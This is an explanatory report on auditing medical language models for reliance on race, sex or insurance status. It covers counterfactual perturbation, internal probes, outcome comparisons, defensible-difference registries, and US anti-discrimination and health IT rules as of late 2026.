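# Auditing medical language models for reliance on race, sex or insurance status: internal features, counterfactual perturbation and outcome disparities

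## What it means for a medical language model to rely on race, sex or insurance status

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to follow, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and carry out instructions. A medical language model is one that clinicians, hospitals or insurers use for health care. Some are general models. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) notes that Epic, a major vendor of electronic health records, has built GPT-4 into its software. Hospitals are piloting such models to sort emergency patients by urgency, and researchers use them to pull facts out of clinical notes, estimate a patient's risk of disease and advise on treatment. Insurers are another market, and in *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*,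 Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate decisions on whether to cover reconstructive surgery for head and neck cancer.

The text given to a medical language model often states or hints at a patient's race, sex or insurance status. Auditors call such characteristics protected attributes, although the law often does not protect insurance status. An audit for reliance tests whether a protected attribute changes the model's output when it should not. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, found that 22 of 24 studies reported some demographic bias, but cautioned that studies finding no bias are less likely to be published. Auditors change the attribute in the input and compare the answers (counterfactual perturbation), compare results across real groups of patients, or examine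 and alter the numbers inside the model.

### One triage case, run twice

A 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. His pulse is 96, his blood pressure is 148/90, his oxygen saturation is 97 percent, and he takes a drug for high blood pressure. An auditor puts these facts into a prompt that asks the model how urgent the case is, and runs it twice, beginning once with "58-year-old Black man" and once with "58-year-old white man". The model might rate the Black patient's case level 3 and the white patient's level 2.

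The levels come from the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), the dominant triage scale in American emergency departments. It runs from 1, for patients who need resuscitation, to 5, for those who are not urgent. A triage prompt in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) summarizes the rules for the model, assigning level 1 to a life-threatening condition and level 3 to a patient who will need several resources, such as tests or treatments. A man with chest pain could wait longer if he is rated 3 instead of 2.

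The changed answer might still be due to chance. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a model an identical heart case twice, and it recommended intensive care only the first time. Distinguishing an effect of the word "Black" from this random variation requires running each version repeatedly.

If the difference persists after the auditor has done the repeats, the word changed the output for this case in this wording. This doesn't show whether the model absorbed a stereotype or a true difference in how often a disease occurs, and whether the difference in output counts as a fault is a separate clinical question. One case also can't show a direction across many patients, since the next might go the other way. Nor does the test show what would have happened had this man been white. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that swapping a descriptor tests whether the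 output is invariant to a string of text, whereas a true counterfactual would need a causal model of everything that race affects in a person's life, including where he lives and what care he has had.

An unchanged answer is also weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on the attribute. The scale has only five levels, so a small effect may not be enough to move a case from one level to the next.

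### From text to answer

Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them based on the surrounding text. The numbers at a given layer are its activations. Nobody can look up a single entry for race among them, because a concept such as heart failure is spread over many activations, and each activation contributes to many concepts (*Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, 2026).

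After the last layer the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. If *z* stands for a logit, the odds of "Yes" over "No" are

P(Yes) / P(No) = exp[(*z*<sub>Yes</sub> − *z*<sub>No</sub>) / *T*]

where *T* is a setting called temperature. The quantity in the inner brackets is the logit difference, and it can register an influence that the final answer hides. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, inserted a Black or a white label into hospital notes and asked Google's gemma-2-9B whether the patient was at risk of uterine fibroids. The Black label raised the logit difference by 0.51 on average. At a temperature of 1 that multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 1.67. A probability of 50 percent becomes 62 percent, which will change some answers. A probability of 95 percent becomes 97, and almost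 nobody would notice.

The software then usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, so the same input can produce different answers. Setting the temperature to zero makes it take the highest-scoring token every time. This removes most of the variation, though Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a model running on a provider's servers still gave different answers to the same input at that setting.

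### The records behind the tests

The man with chest pain is invented, but many audits build their cases from real patient records. A large share of those records come from MIMIC, a group of deidentified datasets from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its emergency dataset, MIMIC-IV-ED, covers about 425,000 stays between 2011 and 2019 and includes each patient's sex, race, complaint, vital signs, means of arrival and the ESI level that staff assigned. Other MIMIC datasets contain discharge notes and chest X-rays.

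Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, used these records to write 9,368 short triage cases and made a sex-swapped version of nearly all of them. They acknowledge that the cases omit the patient's appearance, breathing and ability to walk, as well as the ambulance crew's report. Under the ESI handbook, nurses are expected to use such impressions, particularly when choosing between levels 2 and 3. MIMIC also contains no patient names, so researchers who want to test the effect of a name have to invent one.

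Any audit based on these files reflects the patients and practices of a single academic hospital. In the emergency stays that Young and Matthews kept, 58.6 percent of patients were white and 21.9 percent were Black. The recorded ESI level is also a human judgement, so a model that agrees with it perfectly may be reproducing whatever bias the triage staff had.

### Encoding, reliance and disparity

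People who say that a model "uses" an attribute such as race may mean three different things. Encoding means that the attribute can be read from the model's activations. Reliance means that the attribute, or a proxy for it, changes the model's output. Outcome disparity means that the model's decisions, errors or effects differ between groups of real patients. People routinely treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another, and that inference is often wrong.

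A model can encode a patient's race without relying on it. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) imagine a network that sorts objects by colour using two measurements. The same measurements, weighted differently, would sort the objects by shape, so shape could be recovered from the network's internals even though it plays no part in decisions about colour. Whether a disease detector uses the racial information in its earlier layers likewise depends on the weights in its final layer, so finding that information is not enough to show reliance.

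Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured the gap between encoding a characteristic and using it. A simple classifier could read a patient's sex from the models' activations with an AUROC of 0.942. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The researchers then subtracted the part of the activations that predicted sex and retrained the disease classifiers on what remained. Accuracy fell by less than 0.001. These were image models, and the result rules out only one simple kind of use, because the subtraction removed only linear traces of sex and a more flexible classifier could still recover it.

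Young and Matthews found that DeepSeek-V3.1 relied on sex without producing much disparity. When they swapped the patient's sex and first name, the model changed its ESI level in 12.0 percent of pairs, and it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. Yet the shares of women and men who received level 1 or 2 differed by only 0.024, within the 0.05 that Young and Matthews had set in advance as acceptable. Among patients given the same level, the proportions of women and men whom the hospital went on to admit differed by at most 0.013. A hospital that checked only group totals would therefore have passed the model. The difference in shares was small because nearly a third of the changes ran against men and cancelled part of the effect, leaving a net shift in about 4 percent of pairs, and because only changes between levels 2 and 3 affect the share of patients who receive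 level 1 or 2.

A model's output can differ between patient groups without the model relying on group membership, because the patients' health may differ. *Disparities in seizure outcomes revealed by large language models* (Xie, Ojemann and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to read epilepsy notes and record whether each patient had been free of seizures. It found little evidence that the model was biased against any group, but the model was more likely to record seizures in women, patients with public insurance and patients from poorer postcodes. *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers* (Ojemann, Xie and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with a different model, Llama 2, on 84,675 notes from 25,612 patients. It reproduced 10 of the 11 significant differences, and the discrepancies were confined to sex. The two models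 could share a bias, so their agreement is not proof, but the most likely explanation is that the patients' health does differ between groups. In that case, a model whose output showed no difference would be misreading the notes.

The three claims are not fully independent. If the word "Black" changes a model's answer, it must also change some of the model's activations, because the model computes its answer from them. Any reliance on a stated label therefore changes the activations, even if auditors fail to find the change.

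### The paths from attribute to output

Whether an audit catches reliance depends on how the attribute reaches the output, and there are three broad routes.

The shortest is the stated label. The note says "Black", "F" or "Medicaid", and the word itself shifts the scores.

Proxy features are inputs that correlate with an attribute and can stand in for it, such as a name, a postcode or arrival by ambulance. In the hospital notes that Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, some sentences describe the patient as an "AA female", while others mention only a Spanish interpreter or recent immigration from France. A model can still rely on such proxies after explicit labels are deleted. Only 4.3 percent of the notes that Ahsan and Wallace used mentioned race, yet a single component of gemma-2-9B's activations separated Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.72. Insurance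 status is both an attribute under test and a proxy for income.

The remaining reason a model's answers can differ between groups is that the groups differ clinically. They differ in which diseases they have and in how sick they are when they reach a hospital, sometimes because they received worse care earlier. A model that receives only vital signs and test results will therefore give the groups different answers, and those differences may be appropriate.

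These routes often overlap in practice. A drug in the medication list, for example, can be both a proxy and a clinical fact. Ahsan and colleagues describe earlier research in which GPT-4 was asked to write up typical patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Women made up 97 percent of the patients it described, but they are only about 66 percent of people with the disease. The model's association between women and the disease exaggerates a real difference in the population. If that association later influences a diagnosis because the note says "woman", the model is relying on the stated label, wherever the association came from.

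The audit methods cover these routes unevenly. Work on a model's internals takes up two rows below because it involves two different tests. One uses a simple classifier, called a probe, to read an attribute from the model's activations, and the other alters the activations and checks whether the answer changes.

| Method | Stated label | Proxy features | Real clinical differences |
|---|---|---|---|
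| Counterfactual perturbation | Detects its effect when the auditor swaps the label | Detects only the proxies that the auditor swaps | Cannot detect them, because the clinical facts stay fixed |
| Comparison of patient groups | Counts its effect in the total | Counts their effect in the total | Counts their effect in the total, and cannot by itself separate it from the rest |
| Probe | Shows that the information is present | Shows that the information is present, even with no label in the text | May pick up illness that merely goes with the attribute |
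| Altering activations | Tests whether the altered part affects the answer | Tests the same, for cues that share that part | May disturb clinical information along with the attribute |

In the chest-pain case, swapping "Black" for "white" would test only the first column. If the prompt had also contained the man's postcode, the postcode would have been the same in both versions, so the swap would not have revealed any effect it had.

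### Who can look inside

Anyone who can send text to a model and receive its answers, for example through a provider's API, can run perturbation tests. Comparing patient groups requires the same access plus patient records. Probing and altering activations require the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, which the makers of models such as GPT-4 do not release. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow all of these tests. They also let an auditor control the random draws used to generate answers. For example, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit that covers open-weight models, pairs the versions of each case on the same random seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws.

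Outside researchers cannot inspect the internals of a closed model, so they study an open one instead. Ahsan and colleagues used OLMo-7B-Instruct as a substitute for GPT-4 after checking that the two behaved similarly. Women made up 97 percent of the sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 invented and 98 percent of those OLMo invented, compared with roughly 64 percent of real patients. A substitute should at least behave like the original, but similar behaviour does not establish a similar mechanism. Hu and colleagues compared three open models of about the same size, from American, French and Chinese developers, and found that the internal units sensitive to race differed substantially between them. A hospital that buys a product built on a closed model can test its answers but depends on the developer for evidence about the model's internals.

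## Deciding which differences count as a fault

When a model answers two versions of a case differently, an auditor needs a standard for judging the difference. An audit therefore begins with a written list of which differences clinicians could defend, and in which direction, for each attribute and each decision. An auditor who sets the standard after seeing the results can excuse almost any difference, or condemn one that any clinician would have expected.

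### A registry of defensible differences

Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote such a list for their audit software and call it a confounded-pair registry. Each entry pairs an attribute with a task for which the attribute carries real clinical information, and gives the one direction of difference that a clinician could defend. For example, patients with limited English proficiency suffer more adverse events, so the registry lists earlier follow-up and more referrals for them as defensible. If a model's answers differ in that direction, the auditor reports the difference but doesn't call it bias. Later follow-up would still count against the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues rejected exemptions that cover both directions, because these would excuse the disparities the audit is meant to find.

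The researchers deliberately left some pairs out of the registry. Insurance status has no exemption for urgency or pain relief. Age has no entry at all, because an exemption in either direction would hide a known harm. Emergency staff are known to under-triage older patients and also to escalate care too far at the end of life. Stigmatizing language in a patient's notes is not exempt for any attribute. The researchers fixed the registry on 27 June 2026, two months before their first model runs, and their public code history shows the date.

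The registry has two weaknesses as a model for other auditors. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose every direction themselves, without a clinician's ruling. The registry also sets no limit on the size of a difference in an exempted direction, so a similar registry might well exempt GPT-4's exaggeration of the share of women among rheumatoid arthritis patients. Where good prevalence figures exist, an auditor can add an upper limit to the entry.

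Bellibatlu and colleagues also plan to define a band of acceptable actions for each task, so that an auditor can tell a shift between two defensible answers from a shift into clinical error. An independent clinician is supposed to approve each band. So far one geriatrician has reviewed four drafts, two of them outside her specialty, and the researchers don't yet treat any band as settled. Even an approved band would miss some faults, because it is based on published rules from the same health system whose disparities prompted the audit. For example, a model that gave every group too little pain relief could stay inside the band and appear fair.

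### Sex, race and insurance status

For the three attributes, part of an auditor's list might look like this:

| Attribute | Decision | Accept | Count as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Pregnancy test for abdominal pain | More tests for women of childbearing age | Fewer tests for them |
| Sex | Urgency of chest pain | Nothing | Any consistent difference |
| Race | Estimate of kidney function | Nothing | Any consistent difference |
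| Insurance status | Choice between equally effective drugs | A cheaper drug for a patient who has to pay | A less effective drug |
| Insurance status | Urgency | Nothing | Any consistent difference |

A model should clearly order pregnancy tests more often for women than for men, so this difference is not a fault. A 26-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain, for example, could have an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill her if it ruptures.

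Chest pain is a harder case because coronary disease is more common in men at 58, so a model that gives a woman of that age a somewhat lower probability of a heart attack may be right. But the ESI puts patients in a high-risk situation at triage level 2, and a possible heart attack is one in either sex. An auditor can therefore accept the lower probability and still count a less urgent triage level as a fault.

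In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested the effect of sex only on 118 emergency cases in which they considered it clinically irrelevant. This makes any difference easier to interpret, but it leaves out cases where sex matters and a model might give it too much weight.

For race, the clearest example is kidney function. Laboratories estimate it by applying a formula to a blood test result, which gives the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). Older American formulas raised the eGFR if the patient was Black. The network that sets US transplant policy, OPTN (2022), warned that this could overestimate a Black patient's kidney function by as much as 16 percent. An adult who is not on dialysis starts to accrue waiting time for a transplant only when eGFR falls to 20 or below. With a 16 percent overestimate, a patient whose true value is 18 would get a result of 20.9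 and would not start accruing waiting time.

In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) followed 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease, who reached the threshold sooner when the formula left race out. The commonly used estimates also matched directly measured kidney function poorly, so deleting the race term doesn't make the formula accurate.

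A new equation without race appeared in 2021, so an auditor today should accept no racial difference in this estimate. An auditor in 2015 might have written the opposite, which is why each entry needs a date and a source. Language models learn from text that contains both versions, and Bellibatlu and colleagues cite earlier research in which such models repeated race-based medical misconceptions.

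Insurance status can legitimately affect which drug a doctor picks. A patient with high blood pressure and no insurance may never collect an expensive branded drug, so suggesting an equally effective generic helps him. But his insurance has no bearing on how soon a doctor should see him. Pain relief is a less clear case, because an insurer's formulary, its list of covered drugs, could be used as an excuse for giving some patients weaker treatment. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't exempt insurance-based differences in pain relief. An auditor can separate treatment strength from affordability by first asking the model how strong the treatment should be, and only then asking which equivalent product the patient can afford.

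### How far medicine has removed race

A growing number of specialties and institutions are giving up tools that use race, according to *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF. But the trade magazine For The Record describes a study that identified 48 clinical calculators that used race, of which only seven had dropped it.

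Kidney function has received the most attention, but *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide switch to it for medication decisions.

Lung-function testing is further behind. The Markup's *Is the Patient Black?* (2025) explains that race-based equations change the lung capacity doctors expect of Black patients, which makes it harder for them to join a transplant waiting list. The American Thoracic Society, the professional society for lung specialists, promotes a race-neutral replacement in *ATS is On a Mission to Take Race Out of Lung Function*. But five of the eight New York City institutions that chose to work on these tests were still planning in 2024, according to the Digital Medicine Society's *De-implementing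 racial bias in healthcare step 3*. The California Health Care Foundation blames divided responsibility, since clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers each control part of the problem. An auditor therefore has to find out which version of a formula a hospital uses before judging a model's answer against it.

The best evidence on effects comes from kidney transplants. US transplant programmes had until January 2024 to identify Black candidates whose waiting time had started late because of the old kidney formulas, and to credit them with the lost time. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated with Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients* reports that more than 21,000 candidates gained an average of 1.7 years, and that the policy was associated with 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The study compared transplant rates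 before and after the change, so other developments may account for part of the increase.

Many people also did not receive the credit. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that only 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital received it. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records to prove their claim.

Removing race from a clinical calculation may reduce the care a group receives. According to KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, the standard calculator for heart disease risk gave Black patients a higher risk than others with the same risk factors, which could lead doctors to prescribe them more statins. Without the race adjustment, fewer Black patients may qualify for statins.

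Removing race and ethnicity can also distort comparisons between providers. Medicare rates dialysis centres on patient deaths and used to adjust these ratings for race and ethnicity. Without that adjustment, thousands of centres could appear to perform better or worse even though their care has not changed, according to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026).

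### The case for keeping race

Defenders of race adjustment argue that tools become less precise without it. Their argument is most persuasive when they assume that races differ only in the quality of their records, not in biology.

Suppose that 20 percent of people in each of two equally large groups have a family history of some cancer. The cancer develops in 10 percent of those with a family history and 2 percent of those without. Doctors record every family history in group A but only half of them in group B. Among people with no recorded history, the true risk is then 2.0 percent in group A and 2.9 percent in group B, because some people in group B have a family history that was never recorded. A formula that ignores group membership would assign both groups 2.5 percent. It would underestimate the risk in group B, and some people there might miss screening. Adding group membership to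 the formula corrects the underestimate.

The numbers in the example are invented, but the same effect can occur whenever records are less complete for one group than another. Adding race to the formula isn't necessarily the best remedy. Race stands in for whether a doctor asked about family history, and asking would work better. The adjusted formula also overestimates risk for people in group B whose doctors asked and found no family history. Digital Medicine Society's *De-implementing racial bias in healthcare step 4* answers the objection similarly, recommending that tools use the most relevant evidence-based factors instead of broad racial categories.

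Removing race doesn't always reduce accuracy either. Researchers rebuilt a calculator that predicts whether a woman can give birth vaginally after a caesarean without using race, and its AUROC was similar, according to AAFP's *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools*.

So the argument can justify a race term in a particular formula if its developers show that the term improves predictions for the disadvantaged group. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers hospital leaders criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry as a variable. A language model's use of race is harder to defend on these grounds, because nobody fitted its response to the word "Black" to correct a known gap in the records. Anyone who wants to keep that response would have to show that the model's answers about Black patients are more accurate with the label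 than without it.

### Why equal rates can be the wrong target

Demographic parity means that a model makes a decision at the same rate in every group. If *D* = 1 stands for admission to hospital and *G* for a patient's group, parity requires

P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = B)

Equal admission rates are easy to check for because the auditor doesn't need to know who was ill, but the test therefore ignores any difference in need between the groups. If 200 of 1,000 patients in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B need admission, a model that admits exactly those patients fails. A model that admits 150 from each group passes, even though it sends home at least 50 people in group A who need a bed and admits at least 50 in group B who don't.

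Parity makes more sense in a counterfactual test, where the two sets of cases contain the same patients with the same symptoms. Their needs can differ only if the changed attribute matters clinically, so equal rates are a reasonable default. The registry lists the exceptions.

Unequal rates between real patient groups are better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of a fault. An auditor can then compare patients with equal need, for example through error rates, but the record of need may itself be biased. Bellibatlu and colleagues point to a widely used algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. To an auditor who used those scores to measure need, giving Black patients less care would have seemed justified.

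### The dispute over direction

Several audits have found that models rate a Black patient's case as more urgent than an otherwise identical white patient's. Wang and colleagues saw this in all five models they tested. People disagree about whether this difference is a fault.

Wang and colleagues argue that favoring one group of patients is a fault. An emergency department has limited staff and beds, so moving one group forward makes others wait. Unnecessary tests and admissions also cost money and can injure the patients who receive them. Their more fundamental objection is that care comes to depend on a patient's identity rather than medical need.

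Black patients have received less pain relief than white patients for equivalent pain. The opposing argument is that if triage staff have also underrated their urgency, a model that rates it higher may bring them closer to the care they should have had. American medicine has already accepted one race-conscious correction of this kind, the transplant waiting-time credit, which a clinician interviewed by HCPLive (2026) called "really a restorative policy". Medical Xpress (2024) describes a growing movement for "reparative approaches" that treat race as a social construct.

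The data from Wang and colleagues don't settle the matter. The models they tested tended to rate patients as less urgent than hospital staff had, so the extra urgency brought the Black versions slightly closer to the staff's levels in four of the five models. The researchers regard this as arithmetic, since any upward shift brings ratings that are too low closer to the staff's. All five models also exceeded the staff's level more often for the Black version than for the white one, with counts ranging from 7 cases against none to 14 against 2. But if the staff underrated the urgency of Black patients' cases, their levels are a poor standard for judging either result.

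Scarcity alone can't decide the question, since donor kidneys are scarce too and the waiting-time credit moved some candidates ahead of others. A stronger objection is that the evidence differs. Transplant programmes corrected a known error in a known formula for the people it had affected, and based the credit on each patient's own laboratory results. A model that rates patients with the label as more urgent does so whether or not staff would have underrated them, and the size of the effect varies from model to model.

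A hospital that suspects undertreatment can check whether its Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same triage level, and then deliberately set a correction. Without such evidence, an auditor has good reason to count a consistent racial difference in urgency as a fault in either direction. The direction is also worth reporting, because being seen too late and being seen too soon pose different dangers to a patient.

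## What regulators and anti-discrimination law expect

An auditor's list of acceptable differences is a clinical standard, and the law adds a second, much less specific one. As of December 2026, the main rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom prohibit discrimination, and some call for performance figures by patient group. None of them limits how often a model's answer may change with a patient's race or requires anyone to inspect the model's internal features. The US government cut back several of its rules in 2025 and 2026, so any statement about them needs a date.

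### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying the same practice to everyone when it harms one group more than others and the organisation can't justify it. European and British law call these direct and indirect discrimination.

American courts developed a three-step test for disparate impact, mostly in employment cases. The claimant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The organisation can then show that it needs the practice. If it succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less disparity.

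Suppose a model rates the 58-year-old man with chest pain level 2 when the prompt calls him white and level 3 when it calls him Black, and repeated runs confirm the difference. The hospital then has evidence that its software treats patients differently by race, but not proof of illegal disparate treatment, because race claims against federally funded hospitals generally require intent. Software has no intent in the legal sense, so the case would depend on what the hospital's staff knew and chose. The audit can matter because continuing to use a tool after learning that it rates Black patients as less urgent looks much more like a deliberate choice.

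Now suppose the hospital deletes race from every prompt, but the model rates patients from certain postcodes as less urgent. Of 1,000 Black patients who turn out to need admission, it gives 300 a level of 3, 4 or 5, compared with 200 of 1,000 white patients who need admission. A label swap would miss this gap of ten percentage points, but a group comparison would show it, and a disparate-impact claim would start from it. Perturbation still helps with the claim's other steps. Changing only the postcode shows whether postcodes contribute to the gap, and running the model without postcodes shows whether it could do the same job with a smaller gap.

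### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include almost every American hospital. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI also prohibited practices with discriminatory effects. In 2001 the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that individuals could not sue over such effects under Title VI, which left federal agencies to enforce the regulations.

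In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations that December, citing "serious statutory and constitutional concerns" in the Federal Register (2025). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed on 23 July 2026 with a rule that took effect immediately. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, notes that HHS issued the rule without asking for public comment. The rule deleted the ban on criteria and methods that have discriminatory effects. It also deleted a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they had served inadequately.

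The second deletion affects the dispute over models that rate Black patients as more urgent. A hospital that deliberately kept such a shift to compensate for past undertreatment might have cited the deleted provision in its defence, but it no longer can.

HHS argues that the old provisions encouraged organisations to balance outcomes by race to lower their legal risk. The worry is reasonable, since a hospital can equalise its admission rates by admitting the wrong patients. But disparate-impact law allowed unequal rates if an organisation could justify the difference. When the Justice Department changed its rules, the National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* objected that policies can appear neutral on paper and still cause harm. The postcode example is such a policy, and HHS can no longer act under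 Title VI on the disparity alone.

In federal race discrimination cases, HHS's Office for Civil Rights says it will still consider statistical disparities between groups, along with other evidence, when it judges whether discrimination was intentional. The July rule changes only the Title VI regulations, so claims under other federal statutes, state law or foreign law need separate analysis.

For a hospital concerned only with Title VI, perturbation tests have become more important evidence than outcome comparisons, because they bear directly on different treatment. It would still be a mistake to stop comparing outcomes, because those comparisons are the hospital's best chance of noticing harm through a proxy that nobody thought to swap.

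### The duty under Section 1557

The federal rule that applies most directly to medical language models is 45 CFR 92.210, which HHS issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It covers "patient care decision support tools". *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines these as any tool, automated or not, that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. The definition includes both language models and paper scoring charts.

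Under this provision, organisations must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through such tools. They have a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these attributes. For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The prohibition took effect on 5 July 2024, and organisations had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the other two duties.

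A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation on 22 October 2025, insofar as they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. HHS confirmed in a Federal Register (2026) notice on 2 June 2026 that the other provisions remain in force, and 92.210 is not among those the court struck down. The online code still showed the voided wording in July 2026, so anyone checking it needs the notice as well. The ruling doesn't affect audits that compare women with men.

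The duties fall on the organisation that uses the tool. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a law firm's summary, lists hospitals, health care providers and health insurers as examples. A developer that receives no federal health funding has no duty under the provision, even though it knows the most about the model.

The wording about inputs suits older tools better than language models. A kidney formula either has a race term or doesn't, whereas a language model's input is whatever the note contains, and some notes state the patient's race but most don't. On a cautious reading, any model that receives whole notes has inputs that measure race and sex. A postcode doesn't measure race in the ordinary sense of "measure", so a tool that uses postcodes but no race label may fall outside the duties to identify and reduce risk, though the general prohibition still applies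 to it.

The provision doesn't define a reasonable effort. When HHS published the regulation in May 2024, it said it might consider an organisation's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. HHS doesn't require perturbation tests or group comparisons, but dated records of them would be good evidence of such a process.

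The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* notes that many tools used in health care fall outside the definition. Another section of the regulation, 92.207, partly fills this gap by prohibiting insurers from denying or limiting coverage on the basis of race, sex or the other listed attributes. If a covered insurer used GPT-4o to decide real requests for head and neck reconstruction, as Wu and colleagues had it do in simulation, this section would apply whether or not the model counted as a decision support tool. Insurers may still refuse coverage for legitimate, nondiscriminatory reasons, such as a lack of medical necessity.

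An organisation that violates Section 1557 can lose federal funds. HHS enforces Section 1557 through the mechanisms of older civil rights laws, and for race that law is Title VI. The change of July 2026 therefore leaves it unsettled how far HHS can still use Section 1557 against unintended racial effects.

### The disclosure rule that ends on 28 December 2026

A hospital can't easily find out whether a tool uses race unless the developer discloses it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies electronic health record software, addressed this in its HTI-1 rule. Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about it, called source attributes. These "model cards" cover whether the tool takes race, ethnicity, language or sex as an input, how well the training data represented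 different groups, what the developer did to make the output fair, and any measurements of fairness. Developers also had to apply risk management to the tools.

ONC removed both requirements in its HTI-5 rule, announced on 26 October 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) makes most of the rule effective 60 days after publication. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary for hospitals, gives that date as 28 December. The disclosure requirement is therefore still in force in early December.

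ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but the final version removes 14. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC scaled back its approach significantly but kept the plan to abolish the model cards.

ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Section 1557 regulation. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility at the proposal stage. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers are the hospital teams that buy tools and oversee their safety. This answers ONC's first point well, because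 a committee deciding whether to buy a tool can use a description of its training data even if a triage nurse can't.

The removal also makes it harder for hospitals to comply with Section 1557, which still requires them to try to identify tools that take race as an input. Developers will no longer have to tell hospitals whether a tool does so under the certification programme.

Model cards were never a substitute for an audit. They contained the developer's own figures, which might come from other hospitals and patients. Even if a card said that a language model had no race field, the model could still rely on race through the free text of a note.

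### FDA rules and exempt software

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from that category. To be exempt, software must support a health professional's decision, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

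The FDA's guidance has treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, because a clinician may not have time to review its reasoning. A model that rates chest pain in an emergency department is therefore more likely to need FDA review than one that suggests routine follow-up. In January 2026 the agency relaxed the guidance, and it now chooses not to regulate some tools that offer only a single recommendation.

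Language models are a poor fit for the condition that a doctor be able to review the basis for a recommendation. A model can always produce a clinical rationale, but the rationale may not mention the word that changed the answer. If the word "Medicaid" lowered the urgency a model assigned to a patient, a doctor who read an explanation about vital signs would have no way to notice.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI in software that is a medical device. It recommends that developers test their devices on data that represent the intended patients and report performance by subgroup, including sex, age, race and ethnicity. FDA guidance doesn't bind developers, and a draft carries even less weight. The draft's advice on bias focuses on comparing groups of patients, so a developer could follow it without testing whether changing only the race in a case changes the model's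 output.

### State laws

States disagree about disparate impact. A Texas statute in force since 1 January 2026 prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under the statute disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. New Jersey's attorney general said in January 2025 guidance that an organisation can be liable for an automated tool's disparate impact even if it intended no discrimination and another company built the tool.

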